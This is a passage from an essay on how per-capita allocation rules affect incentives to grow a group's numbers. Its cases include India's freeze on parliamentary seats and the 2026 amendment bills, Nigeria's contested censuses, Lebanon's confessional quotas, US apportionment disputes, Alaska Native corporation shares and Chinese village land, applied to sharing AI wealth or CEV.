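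N. Chandrababu Naidu, chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, made similar calls, but his main concern was ageing. The Wire's *Why Naidu, Stalin’s Calls for ‘More Children’ Smack of Patriarchy, Apathy* discussed both men's appeals and mentioned the ageing of the southern states as well as the seats they could lose. In July 2025, Naidu said that southern states could lose representation. But when he presented a draft population policy in March 2026, he talked mostly about the economy, as Hindustan Times' *Andhra plans incentives for 2nd, 3rd child* reported. He told the state assembly that fertility had fallen from 3.0 children per woman in 1993 to 1.5, and that 23% of the state's people could be over 60 by 2047.

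In May he promised 30,000 rupees (roughly $300) for a third child and 40,000 for a fourth, according to Business Standard's *Andhra CM Naidu promises cash incentives for third, fourth child* (2026). The draft policy also included 1,000 rupees a month for five years for a third child, and free education up to the age of 18. He had once taken the opposite position, promoting family planning and bringing in a law that barred people with more than two children from running in local elections.

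Hindustan Times' *What's behind Andhra's ‘have 3-4 kids’ cash incentive?* suggested a wider political motive, because Naidu spoke a few weeks after parliament had rejected a bill to redistribute seats. The timing is weak evidence, since he had promised a population policy the previous July and published the draft in March, before the government introduced that bill. An ageing state would also have reasons to want more births even if its seats were guaranteed.

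In Tamil Nadu, fertility has fallen below 1.4 and about 16% of people are over 60. *未富先老，印度人口危机来了* (凤凰网, 2026) reported in August that the state's health minister was considering payments like Andhra's.

There seems to be no study of whether any of this has changed the number of births. It is too early for one in Andhra. The government was still planning the scheme in July 2026, according to *Naidu Says AP To Shift Focus From Population Control To Population Preservation* (Ilyas, 2026), and a child conceived after the May announcement would not be born until early 2027. The India Forum's *South Indian Politicians Want Larger Families* predicts that policies built on political rhetoric and incentives will fail if they ignore what researchers know about fertility.

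No one appears to have measured how the freeze affected births. That would be hard, because it began in every state at once and left no states for comparison. Birth rates then fell in both the north and the south, as they did in most of the world.

Even a strong response would have moved very few seats. On the 2011 figures, Tamil Nadu would have needed about 16 million more people, with no change elsewhere, to be entitled to its present 39 seats. It has fewer than a million births a year, so even doubling them would have taken more than 16 years to close the gap. Andhra Pradesh had about 670,000 births in 2023, and a seat represents about 2.2 million people. If Naidu's payments raised births by 12%, the increase that Milligan attributed to Quebec's much larger bonus, the extra births would take about 28 years to add up to one seat.

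As a party leader, Stalin could protect his state's seats much faster by campaigning to change the rule than by raising the birth rate. His calls for people to have more children make more sense as part of that campaign than as a plan to increase the state's population.

### Two bills in 2026

The national government introduced the first bill, the Constitution (131st Amendment) Bill, in April 2026. The government wanted to reserve a third of the Lok Sabha's seats for women in time for the 2029 election. Parliament had approved the quota in 2023 but delayed it until after a new census and a redrawing of constituencies. To avoid this delay, the government proposed using the 2011 census. It also proposed raising the maximum size of the house from 550 members to 850, which would let parties bring in women without dropping so many sitting men.

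The dispute was over how to divide the extra seats. The home minister, Amit Shah, told MPs that every state would get about 50% more, according to Hindustan Times' *Will South India lose Lok Sabha seats after delimitation?*. The South would go from 129 seats to 195 in a house of 816, and its share would hardly change.

The bill contained no such promise. PRS Legislative Research's *The Constitution (One Hundred and Thirty-First Amendment) Bill, 2026* explains that it would have ended the freeze and given each state seats in proportion to its population. Surya and Sriram calculated that Tamil Nadu would then have had 48 seats in the larger house instead of the 59 Shah described, and Kerala 22 instead of 30. Uttar Pradesh would have had 133, compared with 120 under a uniform increase. No large state would have lost a seat, but the South's share would have fallen to about 20.5%. Under majority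 voting, a region's share of seats matters more than how many it has, so southern politicians had good reason to ignore the assurance that their states would all have more MPs.

Stalin called the plan a historic injustice and burned a copy of the bill. On 17 April, 298 MPs voted for the bill and 230 against, which left it 54 votes short of the two-thirds majority a constitutional amendment needs.

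The South could still lose seats despite the defeat. Under the 2001 amendment, the freeze still ends with the first census after 2026, and India is carrying out a census with a reference date of 1 March 2027. If parliament did nothing, that count would determine how seats are redistributed. The South would do worse than on the 2011 figures, because the gap has widened since.

In November the government returned with the Constitution (132nd Amendment) Bill, which wrote Shah's assurance into the text. The Daily Jagran's *131st vs 132nd Amendment Bill* reports that every state and territory would receive 50% more seats than it has now, and that the proportions between states would stay fixed until 2051. Officials would use the latest published census only to redraw boundaries inside each state. The 50% increase leaves some states with a half seat, and Hindustan Times' *Delimitation bills passed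 after marathon Parliament sitting* reports that the government's map rounds Tamil Nadu's 58.5 seats up to 59 and Punjab's 19.5 up to 20.

The Lok Sabha passed the new bill by 363 votes to 166 on 1 December, and the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, passed it by 177 to 65 on 3 December. Mint reports that Stalin's party, the DMK, supported it after he obtained written commitments that Tamil Nadu would keep its 7.18% of the seats and that the 1971 figures would remain in use for another 25 years. The BJD, a party from Odisha, switched to supporting the bill after the government agreed to give that state 32 seats. Odisha would have had about 28 if seats had been allocated by 2011 population.

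Regional interest doesn't explain every vote. The Samajwadi Party and the RJD, whose support lies mainly in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, opposed the April version of the bill, which would have given those states more seats. They also opposed the new bill, though that is consistent with wanting more seats for those states. The governing BJP, which is strong in the north, gave up a redistribution that would probably have helped it, because it needed southern votes.

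To become law, the amendment still needs ratification by at least 14 of the 28 state legislatures and then the president's assent. The legislatures can accept or reject the bill but can't change it. As of 5 December 2026, officials had only just asked the states to vote, according to ETV Bharat's *After Parliament Nod, RS Secretariat Asks States To Ratify Constitution 132nd Amendment* (2026).

### Is the freeze fair?

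Supporters of the freeze appeal mainly to fairness between states. The national government asked every state to lower its birth rate, and the southern states did so early. Supporters argue that it would be perverse for those states to lose seats as a result to states that were slower. Mehrotra (2026), in *Delimitation after 2026*, makes this case against dividing seats by population alone. A second argument concerns federalism. India's states have their own languages and parties, and a region that expects to lose influence permanently may become less willing to accept national decisions. This argument doesn't depend on why populations changed, so the evidence about mortality and migration doesn't weaken it.

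The main objection is that people, not states, cast votes. By the 2011 figures, a voter in Rajasthan has about three-fifths as much influence on the makeup of the Lok Sabha as a voter in Kerala. McMillan wrote that denying people an equal voice because they live in a fast-growing state is "clearly indefensible". Most Rajasthanis alive today were born after 1971 and did not choose how many children their parents' generation had. Their influence is also reduced by the same amount whether they have one child or six.

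McMillan also saw no good reason to choose 1971. He argued that if parliament wanted to encourage states to lower their birth rates, it should have used the 2001 populations, since states could no longer change their earlier growth. He suspected that the real concern was the balance of power between north and south. The debates of 2026 support him. The DMK bargained over Tamil Nadu's percentage of the seats, and several southern governments by then wanted more births, so slowing population growth could hardly be the purpose of keeping the 1971 figures for another 25 years.

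Each extension of the freeze also increases the number of seats the southern states stand to lose when it ends, which gives them a stronger reason to demand another. McMillan calculated from 2001 figures that the South would have lost 14 seats under an equal division. On 2011 figures it would lose about 17, and the number has presumably risen since.

The critics' alternatives also have drawbacks. McMillan suggested enlarging the house to 647 seats, so that parliament could follow the 2001 census without taking a seat from any state. Tamil Nadu would have kept its 39 members, but its share of the house would have fallen from 7.2% to 6%, and the events of April 2026 suggest that its leaders would have objected. He also proposed a stronger upper house that would guarantee each state a voice, as the American Senate does, while the lower house gave every citizen an equal voice. The 2026 plans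 do not strengthen the upper house. Surya and Sriram warned in April that leaving the Rajya Sabha at its present size while the Lok Sabha grew by half would weaken it in joint sittings, where the two houses vote together to settle disagreements.

India has found a compromise for dividing tax revenue among the states. The Fifteenth Finance Commission's recommended formula for 2021 to 2026 used the 2011 population instead of the 1971 one, so that newer residents were counted. It also gave 12.5% of the weight to a measure that favoured states with low fertility. A similar bonus would be much harder to adopt for parliamentary seats, because it would openly make some citizens' votes count for more than others'.

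A freeze removes the reward for births only while people expect it to last. If a state government believed that parliament would reallocate seats using a new census in 2051, it would have 25 years in which extra children could still win it seats. A government that expected another extension, like the one in 2001 and the one now happening, would not have that reason to encourage births, but voters in the fastest-growing states would have little hope of an equal vote.

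## Disputed censuses and other ways to enlarge a count

Having more children is a slow and expensive way to gain weight under a per-capita rule, and groups have often used quicker ones. They have exaggerated their numbers, blocked new counts, changed the rules about whom to count, and put off acting on results they disliked. Most of these methods require control over the count or the law, which a small sect with large families seldom has. But groups with that control can gain or protect more weight in a few years than births could bring them in decades.

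### Nigeria's extra millions

When Nigeria became independent in 1960, its regions shared the 312 seats in the federal parliament's lower house according to population. The mainly Muslim North had just over half the people, and so just over half the seats. The government also divided revenue and civil service jobs by population, according to Quartz's *The story of how Nigeria's census figures became weaponized*. Southern politicians hoped the May 1962 census would end the North's majority, and they used pamphlets, radio, schools, churches and mosques to mobilise people for it.

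The table gives the regional totals, in millions, from *Contested Numbers* (Serra and Jerven, 2021). The government never officially published the 1962 figures. The 1963 figure for the West includes the Mid-West, a region the government had just carved out of it.

| Region | 1952–53 | 1962 | 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 16.8 (55%) | 22.0 (49%) | 29.8 (54%) |
| East | 7.2 (24%) | 12.3 (27%) | 12.4 (22%) |
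| West | 6.1 (20%) | 10.5 (23%) | 12.8 (23%) |
| Lagos | 0.3 (1%) | 0.5 (1%) | 0.7 (1%) |
| Total | 30.4 | 45.3 | 55.7 |

The 1962 figures would have given the North about 152 seats, five short of a majority. The federal census officer rejected the figures, mainly because the East's total was too high to believe. The East and West had each apparently grown by about 6% a year since 1953, while the North had grown by 3%. Few populations have grown by more than 4% a year through births alone.

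Some of the extra people may have been real. Adepoju and Ebigbola (1979), in *Nigeria*, note that the colonial census of 1952–53 missed people partly because they feared being taxed. By 1963 people associated a high count with seats and public money, which gave them a reason to be counted twice. Many travelled to their home areas to be included there.

After the preliminary 1962 results came out, officials held a further count in the North and reported another nine million people, according to *Politics in the Crisis Years*, in the US Library of Congress's Country Studies series. This restored the North's majority. Every side accused the others of fraud, and the government cancelled the census.

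The government took much more care with the second attempt, in November 1963. It employed almost 150,000 enumerators and limited the count to four days, so that people had less time to move and be counted twice. Enumerators were supposed to see each person they counted and stain that person's thumb. Two weeks earlier, officials had numbered the houses and recorded how many people usually lived in each. In a sample of areas, an inspector from another region worked alongside the local enumerator, which gave officials a separate estimate to compare with the main count.

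The three methods gave very different totals. The main count found 60.1 million people. With Lagos added, the sample implied about 54.4 million and the house count about 47.7 million. Officials settled on 55.7 million by using the main count in some districts and the lower estimates in others. Adepoju and Ebigbola report that demographers later put the true population between 44.8 and 47.9 million, so the house count, the cheapest and simplest of the three methods, may have come closest.

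Michael Okpara, the premier of the East, rejected the result. He said northern officials knew in advance which areas were in the sample, and that enumerators counted travellers without staining their thumbs. In some northern districts, enumerators had supposedly counted more than 900 people a day, when 600 was thought to be about the limit. Enumerators also had to take husbands' word for the number of women in households where custom kept them out of strangers' sight. Ahmadu Bello, the premier of the North, answered that this would have made the count of women too low, not too high.

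It is hard to say which region cheated most. According to Okpara, 28% of northern districts failed every statistical test, compared with 7% of eastern ones. But the regional totals in *Contested Numbers* show that the East's main count exceeded its house count by 38%, and the North's by only 18%. Neither comparison is conclusive, because Okpara self-published the test results, and a region that inflated both its counts would show only a small gap between them. The US Central Intelligence Agency judged in *Nigeria's National Election* (1964) that all the regions had exaggerated.

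The accepted figures gave the North 167 seats, 15 more than the 1962 figures would have. A region growing one percentage point a year faster than the rest would need about 20 years to gain as many seats. But the North may only have recovered a majority it really had. It had 55% of the population in the colonial census and 58% in the 1963 house count, so inflated southern counts could explain why its share fell below half in 1962. If so, the cheating on all sides changed the regions' shares very little, just as two competing groups can both have more children and keep the same shares.

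The East sued the federal government over the census and lost. The dispute helped to break up the governing coalition and worsened relations between ethnic groups in the years before the civil war of 1967–70. A military government cancelled the results of the next census, in 1973, after provisional figures gave the North 64% of the population. The 1991 census counted 89 million people, over 20 million fewer than the government had estimated, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Results Trickle Out From the Nigerian Census* (2007).

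### Lebanon's last census

Lebanon's leaders avoided this kind of fight by not holding a census. The last one was in 1932, when France ruled the country. According to Country Studies, it included Lebanese people living abroad, most of them Christians, which made the Christian majority larger. After independence in 1943, Lebanon gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five that went to Muslims and Druze, so the number of seats was always a multiple of eleven. Under the 1960 law, Christians had 54 seats and Muslims had 45, according to FPRI's *Lebanon Country Study* (2016).

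The fixed ratio protected Christians from the effects of emigration and smaller families. Annahar (2019) reported an estimate that the Christian share of Lebanese citizens had fallen from 58.7% in 1932 to 30.6%. If so, the Muslim population grew about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the Christian one for almost 90 years. Nobody has held a census that could confirm the estimate. However, *Does a Census in Lebanon Make Sense?* (2016) describes voter records that appeared online briefly, probably by mistake, and also showed that Christians were no longer a majority.

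If seats in Lebanon's parliament had followed a regularly updated count, Muslims would probably have gained a majority well before the end of the twentieth century, but under the fixed ratio their higher birth rate gained them no seats. Muslim demands for more power were one cause of the civil war that began in 1975, along with the presence of Palestinian armed groups and interference by other countries. The war killed more than 100,000 people. The Taif agreement of 1989, which helped to end it, gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats. Parliament has had 128 members since 1992, 64 from each side.

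If the 2019 estimate is right, Christians now have about 2.3 times as many seats per person as Muslims. This ratio overstates the difference in voters' influence, because the quota applies to candidates, not voters. MERIP's *Skirting Democracy* (1997) explains that each district had several seats and that candidates ran together on lists. In a mixed district, Muslims can help choose the Christian members, so a group with more voters can gain some influence even when it can't gain seats.

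A new census in Lebanon would not by itself change how seats are divided, because the Taif agreement gives half to Christians and half to Muslims. But it would show how far that split differs from the population. The Nation's *In Lebanon, a Census Is Too Dangerous to Implement* reports that reliable figures could upset a system that also governs cabinet posts and public jobs. India also froze the number of seats each state gets, but it kept holding censuses, so southern and northern politicians can argue from the same numbers.

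### Whom the United States counts

At the 1787 convention that wrote the United States constitution, southern delegates wanted enslaved people to count in full when Congress divided seats in the House of Representatives among the states. Many northern delegates did not want to count them at all, since they couldn't vote and southern law treated them as property. The compromise counted three-fifths of the enslaved population toward a state's total. It applied to direct taxes too, but Congress rarely imposed any.

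Virginia gained the most from this rule. In 1790 it had about 455,000 free people and 293,000 enslaved people, while Pennsylvania had about 431,000 free people and fewer than 4,000 enslaved people. Virginia received 19 seats and Pennsylvania 13. Because presidential electors followed the same formula, the extra southern votes probably decided the election of 1800, in which Thomas Jefferson, a Virginian slaveholder, beat John Adams by 73 electoral votes to 65.

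Births did enlarge this count. The enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost four million in 1860, mostly through births, because Congress had banned the import of enslaved people from 1808. Each child added to the weight of a state whose voters kept that child in slavery. Slaveholders wanted these births mainly because they could sell the children or make them work, so the extra seats were a by-product.

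The Fourteenth Amendment of 1868 replaced the three-fifths rule with a count of "the whole number of persons in each State", apart from Native Americans who did not pay taxes. Southern states could therefore gain seats because slavery had ended, and most of them later stopped nearly all their black citizens from voting. The amendment allows Congress to take seats from a state that denies citizens the vote in this way, but Congress has never done so.

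The same phrase is now central to a dispute about immigrants. The census counts residents whether or not they are citizens. In January 2025 Kansas, Louisiana, Ohio and West Virginia sued to exclude people who are in the country illegally or on temporary visas, according to the American Redistricting Project. Missouri filed a similar case a year later (Levitt 2026, *Missouri v. Dep’t of Commerce*). It claims that it would have had one more seat if these residents had not been counted, and it wants the government to redo the 2020 census, according to Democracy Docket, a news site that covers voting cases.

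Donald Trump supports the change, and in August 2025 he told the Commerce Department, which runs the census, to leave out immigrants in the country illegally. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported in January that neither the department nor the White House had explained what it was doing about this. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Immigrant rights groups seek to dismiss a Republican lawsuit to exclude noncitizens* (2026) reported in February that the Louisiana case was still pending and that Republicans had introduced bills in Congress with the same aim. In June the Census Bureau was still planning the 2030 count, the first that a new rule would normally affect.

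The states with the most undocumented immigrants include Texas and Florida, which usually vote Republican, and California and New York, which usually vote Democratic. Texas could have lost three seats when Trump tried to exclude these immigrants from the count in 2020, according to The Texas Tribune's *Federal court blocks Trump effort to exclude undocumented immigrants*. So it isn't obvious which party would gain. But a change in the definition could move a seat to Missouri immediately, whereas the state would need several hundred thousand more residents to be sure of gaining one through births.

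Rules about whom to count can matter even when they affect few people. After the 2000 census, Utah fell fewer than 1,000 people short of another House seat, which went to North Carolina. The Census Bureau had included soldiers stationed abroad in their home states' totals but left out about 11,000 Mormon missionaries from Utah. Utah sued to have them included and lost.

### Congress ignores the 1920 census

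A group that loses ground in a census can still delay the effects. The 1920 census was the first to find that most Americans lived in towns and cities. Congress was supposed to redistribute House seats to match, and many members from rural states stood to lose theirs. In earlier decades Congress had usually softened such losses by making the House larger, but many members now thought 435 seats were already too many.

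Opponents of redistribution also attacked the census. They said enumerators had missed farm families by visiting in January, and many workers had moved to the cities only for the First World War and would soon go home. Some members wanted to leave out foreigners, who lived mostly in cities. The objection about January was reasonable but could hardly have justified keeping the 1910 figures for a decade. Repeated bills failed, and all five elections from 1922 to 1930 used seats based on the 1910 figures.

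California had 11 seats throughout the 1920s, although its population more than doubled between 1910 and 1930. When Congress finally used a new census, California went to 20 seats, and 21 other states lost 27 seats between them. Most of California's growth came from people moving there. States whose share of the population was shrinking could delay reapportionment with almost no effort, but to keep their share through births, they would have needed enough children to match the growth of Los Angeles and Detroit.

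In 1929 Congress passed a law that reallocates seats after each census unless Congress decides otherwise. A group that wanted a delay could no longer get one just by blocking new legislation and had to win a vote for it. India's freeze on seats similarly lapses unless parliament acts, but in 2001 parliament extended it with the required two-thirds majority. An automatic rule helps only when the groups that want to suspend it lack the votes to do so.

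### Migration and citizenship

People who move to a place add to its population immediately, and adults can usually vote there long before a new baby could. In 1854 Congress let the settlers of Kansas decide whether to allow slavery there. Opponents of slavery set up companies to help like-minded people move to the territory. In March 1855 thousands of slavery's supporters crossed the border from neighbouring Missouri, voted and went home. A census shortly beforehand had found 2,905 eligible voters, but officials counted more than 6,000 votes. Over the next few years, settlers from free states became a clear majority, and Kansas banned slavery. Most of them had come for land, so organised migration was only partly responsible for the outcome.

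Governments can also enlarge or limit a group by deciding who becomes a citizen. In 1994 Lebanon naturalised more than 150,000 people, most of them Muslims, and a Christian organisation challenged the decree in court. Lebanon has refused citizenship to most Palestinian refugees, who are mainly Sunni Muslims, partly because they would change the religious balance. A Lebanese woman married to a foreigner usually can't pass her citizenship to her children, so their births may add nothing to her community's official numbers. Politicians have defended that rule on similar grounds.

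Moving to another country doesn't increase a group's weight in a worldwide count. But if one country divided the income from its own AI companies among its residents, people would have a strong reason to move there, and existing residents would have a reason to keep them out or make them wait. Alaska already requires people to live in the state for a full calendar year before they qualify for its dividend.

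Persuasion can change a group's share of a worldwide count without any births, as migration can in a national count. When an adult joins a religious or political group, that group gains a member without paying to raise them, and the group they left loses one.

### Counting people for an AI

An equal dividend from AI would require proof that each claimant exists and claims only once. Fingerprints and eye scans can provide most of this proof for adults. India's Aadhaar system has used them to issue identity numbers to more than 1.3 billion people. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, scans people's irises to check that each account belongs to a different person. Its founders have suggested that it could help distribute income from AI.

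These methods work worst for babies, whose fingerprints are hard to scan reliably. Aadhaar takes no fingerprints or iris scans from children under five and links their records to a parent's instead. So it would be easier to invent a baby than an adult, and doing so would avoid the cost of raising a real child. Requiring a birth certificate would exclude many real children. In 2024 UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, estimated that about 150 million children under five had no birth registration.

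Under a rolling count, families would also have a reason to hide deaths. In 2010, officials in Tokyo went to congratulate Sogen Kato, supposedly the city's oldest man at 111. Police found that he had been dead for about 30 years and that his family had been collecting pension money.

Fake names would be less useful under CEV, because an invented person has no wishes for the AI to extrapolate. If the AI could find and model every living human itself, it might not need a census. But people would then have to trust the count and the company that built the AI, with no practical way to check the result.

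Someone would also have to decide who counts as a living person. About 130 million children are born each year, so nearly 100 million pregnancies that will end in a birth are under way at any moment. Counting those future children would add more than 1% to the world total. Sub-Saharan Africa would gain the most relative to its size, since it has almost a third of the world's births but only about 15% of its people. This decision would be much easier to make fairly before anyone knew the date of the count.

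Nigeria's experience suggests that rivals may not trust even a carefully run census. In 2006 the government moved senior census officials away from their home states and invited monitors from the European Union, which paid part of the cost. Obono and Omoluabi (2014), who worked on the monitoring mission, say in *Technical and political aspects of the 2006 Nigerian population and housing Census* that officials still had motives and opportunities to manipulate the figures. Many managers of local areas moved only to another area in the same state, and arrived a few weeks before the count. Lagos State later published its own total of about 17.5 million, almost twice the federal figure of nine million.

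Modern statistical methods can create new reasons for distrust. Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues* (2026) describes a lawsuit by America First Legal, a conservative law firm, over two methods that the Census Bureau used in 2020. One adds small random errors to published local figures so that nobody can identify individuals. The bureau didn't apply these errors to the state totals that determine House seats, but most people can't check that. An AI's count of humanity would be far harder to check, and groups unhappy with the result would have at least as much reason to doubt it.

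Good verification could also make births more important. Nigerian politicians had little need to encourage larger families when enumerators could record villages that did not exist. If nobody could invent people, change the definition or block a recount, a group that wanted more weight would need to have more children or persuade outsiders to join. Persuasion would still be faster, but insular groups such as the Amish make few converts, so births would be almost their only way to grow.

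## Shares fixed for the people alive on one date

A rule could stop groups from gaining weight through births by giving shares only to people alive on a set date and never issuing more. A group's total would then stay the same however many children its members had afterwards. Alaska Native corporations and many Chinese villages have worked roughly like this for decades, and both have had trouble over people born after the cutoff.

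### How a fixed list works

The two villages, with 100 people each, divide a fixed sum equally among everyone on the list. If the list closes before the first village has its 20 births, that village keeps 50% of the sum instead of rising to about 54.5%. A group with *g* of the *n* people on the list holds a share of *g*/*n*, and later births change neither *g* nor *n*. The extra children therefore lower income per head only in the village that has them. Counting the children, it drops there from 0.5% of the sum to about 0.42%, while the other village stays at 0.5%.

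Fixed-cohort shares also need rules for selling them and for what happens to them when a holder dies. If people can sell their shares, the list determines only who holds them at the start. In 1992 Russia gave a voucher for shares in state companies to every citizen alive on 2 September. Many people soon sold theirs for a few dollars, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of Russian industry.

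If survivors divide the share of anyone who dies, a group with many young members gains for decades without another birth. Suppose a younger group and an older group each have 100 people on the list, and after 50 years 80 of the younger group and 40 of the older group are alive. The younger group then has two-thirds of the total. Everyone would gain from other people's deaths, and the last survivor would own everything.

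If shares are fixed on one date and can be inherited, a group's total stays about the same unless its members leave their shares to outsiders, and each heir in a large family gets a smaller piece. People born after that date receive only what they inherit or what others choose to give them.

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), there is nothing to sell or inherit, so people born after the chosen date would depend on how much the people alive on that date cared about them.

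Births after the date could still matter indirectly. With about 130 million births a year, people born after the list closed would outnumber the survivors on it in roughly 40 years. If they could vote or protest, they could push to reopen the list, and a group with many of them would then gain from its numbers.

### Choosing the date

Announcing a future date gives people a reason to have children before it, because children born afterward get no share. Most groups would gain little from this, since even ten years of doubled births would raise a group from 1% of all shares to only about 1.12%. For a single family, though, one more share could be worth a lifetime's income.

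Parents have responded to much smaller sums. In May 2004 Australia announced a payment of A$3,000 for every child born on or after 1 July. The economists Joshua Gans and Andrew Leigh estimated that parents and doctors delayed more than 1,000 births so that the babies would qualify. An AI dividend would instead give parents a reason to hurry births, and babies delivered weeks early are more likely to die or fall ill. Counting pregnancies that later end in a live birth would remove that danger, but it would also let parents conceive a qualifying child closer to the date.

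A date in the past gives nobody time to react, but each year further back leaves out another year's children. The obvious compromise is the day of the announcement, which governments often use for tax changes to keep people from rushing to avoid them. That works only if the plan stays secret until then. One participant in the discussion of Dr. Evil suggested carrying out CEV in secret and telling the public afterwards, but admitted that as a member of the public they would distrust any organisation that did so.

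### Why 2000 and not 1900?

In the discussion of Dr. Evil, a commenter objected that freezing the count at an earlier year would simply preserve the gains of groups that had multiplied before then, and asked how far back to go. A list from about 2000 would exclude the trillion copies but favor groups that had grown faster than others since 1900. A list from 1900 would keep the gains from before that.

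The choice of date would make a large difference. The table gives shares of world population, based on United Nations estimates.

| Year | Africa | Asia | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 11% | 65% | 21% |
| 1900 | 8% | 57% | 25% |
| 2000 | 13% | 61% | 12% |
| 2025 | 19% | 59% | 9% |

Moving the date from 2025 to 1900 would nearly triple Europe's share and more than halve Africa's. But 1900 is not a neutral starting point, because Europe's population had doubled in the nineteenth century and slave traders had taken millions of people out of Africa.

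A list of living people has to use a fairly recent date. Everyone who was alive in 1900 has died, so an AI would have to reconstruct their wishes, or someone would have to sort the living into groups and weight each group by its 1900 population. Even a list from 2000 would leave out about 3.4 billion people now alive, including more than half of Africans but only about a quarter of Europeans.

One reply is that nobody can game a date that has already passed. This is true of both 1900 and 2000, so if the only aim is to prevent gaming, the best choice is the latest date before anyone could have acted on the rule. Another participant suggested 2004, when the idea of CEV was introduced. They thought this would deal with mass murder as well as mass copying, presumably because the victims would still count. But hardly anyone can have had a child to influence CEV since 2004, and that date would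 exclude nearly three billion people. A date just before a public announcement would work almost as well and exclude far fewer.

A different reply starts from Arbital's argument that the living should be counted because they could support or obstruct the project. Nobody from 1900 can do either, so the argument favours a count at the time of the agreement over any earlier one, without claiming that history has treated every group fairly. But it supports the list only while the people on it are the ones who can obstruct the project, and a generation later other people will be able to do so.

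Gunnar_Zarncke's test, which discounts only growth meant to enlarge a group's share, would also not discount earlier growth, since most of the growth between 1900 and 2000 happened because fewer children died. But groups that had fewer children weren't responding to the rule either, and a recent date would give them smaller shares than an earlier one. China limited most urban couples to one child for over 30 years, and its share of the world's population fell. India kept its 1971 baseline partly to protect states where people had also had fewer children.

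The commenter's objection is strong against the claim that the right date would make shares fair between groups. It is much weaker if the date is meant only to remove the incentive to have more children, because that purpose gives a reason to prefer one date to another. The greater difficulty is explaining why someone born a day after the chosen date should not count if every living person should, regardless of how they came to exist.

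### The Alaska Native corporations

In the late 1960s, oil companies planned a pipeline across land in Alaska that Native people claimed. Congress settled the claims with the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA), which became law on 18 December 1971. Blair (2016) explains in *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* that Native people gave up their claims, and that new companies with Native shareholders received $962.5 million and 44 million acres. There were 13 regional companies and more than 200 village companies.

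To qualify, people generally had to have at least one-quarter Native ancestry and be alive on the day the act became law. White's *A Tradition of Belonging* gives the cut-off for births as 11:59 that night and the number of people enrolled by 1973 as about 74,000. Each received 100 shares in a regional corporation, and village residents received another 100 in a village corporation. Congress was settling a legal claim, so it compensated the people who held the claim at the time.

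Shareholders can't sell their stock or borrow against it, but they can give it to close relatives or leave it to their heirs. According to the Social Security Administration's text of the *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act* (1971), an heir who is neither Native nor descended from a Native person receives dividends but can't vote. The ban on sales was originally due to end after 20 years. Native leaders persuaded Congress to extend it, and by 2016 no corporation had used its right to lift it.

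The cut-off divided families. The Anchorage Daily News article *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes Gerad Godfrey, who was born in 1972 and saw three older siblings receive thousands of dollars. When his father ran for a corporation's board and asked for help with the campaign, Godfrey refused, saying it wasn't his corporation. He later inherited some of his grandmother's stock.

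Inheritance gave younger people a stake, but often a small or late one. Hallie Bissett, who runs an association of village corporations, inherited three shares in her regional corporation, which sometimes paid her only $20 a quarter. In Utqiagvik, a 37-year-old father of four with ten inherited shares couldn't apply for a housing plot because his village corporation reserved the plots for original shareholders.

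In 1988 Congress let each corporation's shareholders decide whether to issue stock to Native people born after the cut-off. It later let them admit descendants with less than one-quarter Native ancestry. Issuing new stock therefore required existing shareholders to vote to dilute their own holdings. At Afognak, a village corporation that paid about $20,000 a year on 100 shares, they could lose a lot of income. Godfrey himself opposed new shares there. He argued that the original shareholders had given up early dividends to build the business, and that younger people would eventually inherit stock.

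Support for admitting descendants has still grown. Among shareholders of the Bristol Bay corporation, it rose from 27% in 1984 to 47% in 1994 and 69% in 2014, according to Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2024). In 2014, though, half said their support depended on keeping their benefits. Support was 72% in a 2024 poll that also included descendants. By then, about 60% of shareholders had inherited their stock or received it as a gift. The corporation thinks this partly explains the growth in support, since many of these shareholders have relatives who received nothing.

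In October 2025 about 86% voted in favour, according to KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025). Each descendant can receive 20 shares, and up to about 12,000 people may qualify. The roughly 5,500 original shareholders together held about 550,000 shares. If all 12,000 descendants enrol and the total payout stays the same, the dividend on each share will fall by about 30%. It would have fallen by almost 70% if descendants had received 100 shares each. The corporation hopes to avoid any fall by increasing its profits.

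Bering Straits Native Corporation's *2025 Annual Meeting Election Results* (2025) announced a similar decision on the same day, with 50 shares for each descendant. Six of the twelve remaining regional corporations had already admitted people born after 1971, so at least eight now have. By 2021, only about half a dozen of the more than 150 village corporations had issued new shares, partly because the process requires lawyers and actuaries whom small corporations can hardly afford.

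Corporations have softened the effect on older shareholders in several ways. Sealaska, in the southeast, gave its elders 100 extra non-voting shares and doesn't let descendants enrol until they are 18. Doyon issues 30 shares to a child and 70 more at 18. Bristol Bay takes back descendants' shares when they die and can reissue them, so the total doesn't include shares for descendants who have died.

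Bristol Bay plans to keep enrolling new generations indefinitely, so it now has a rolling count alongside its fixed list. A family with more children can again collect more of the dividend, though at a fifth of the original rate. There seems to be no research on whether this has affected births at any of the corporations.

The longer a corporation keeps its list closed, the more people it leaves out. When Calista, in western Alaska, opened its list to people born after the cutoff date in 2015, it expected the number of shareholders to rise from 13,000 to at least 38,000, according to Alaska Public Media's *In historic vote, Calista shareholders choose to enroll afterborns* (2015). The existing shareholders chose to let these people in, though they could have kept them out. But they were mostly voting for their own children and grandchildren, while people on a worldwide list would be voting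 mainly for strangers' children.

### Land in Chinese villages

Chinese villages have tried both kinds of count. When the communes broke up around 1980, villages kept ownership of the land and contracted plots to households, usually by the number of people in each. Many then adjusted the plots every few years. Kung and Zhou (1999) describe how villages took land back from people who had died or left and gave it to newborns and newcomers. They argue that complete redivision was the extreme case. Often only the households that had grown or shrunk exchanged land.

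Two officials in Sichuan, Jian Fengming and Hu Xiao, complained that this system encouraged births, because a family with more children could expect more land as well as more labour. Children queued for land in order of age, and some places made those whose births broke the birth limits wait until they were seven. Yang Zonggui made a similar complaint about the communes, which had distributed 60% or 70% of their grain by headcount. All three wanted fewer births and were arguing about incentives, and neither complaint includes a measurement of the effect on births.

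In 1987 Meitan, a county in Guizhou province, began a trial in which each household kept the same land whether it grew or shrank. People called the policy "more people, no more land; fewer people, no less land". The central government recommended it to the whole country in 1993, and a law that took effect in 2003 banned most reallocations during the term of a contract.

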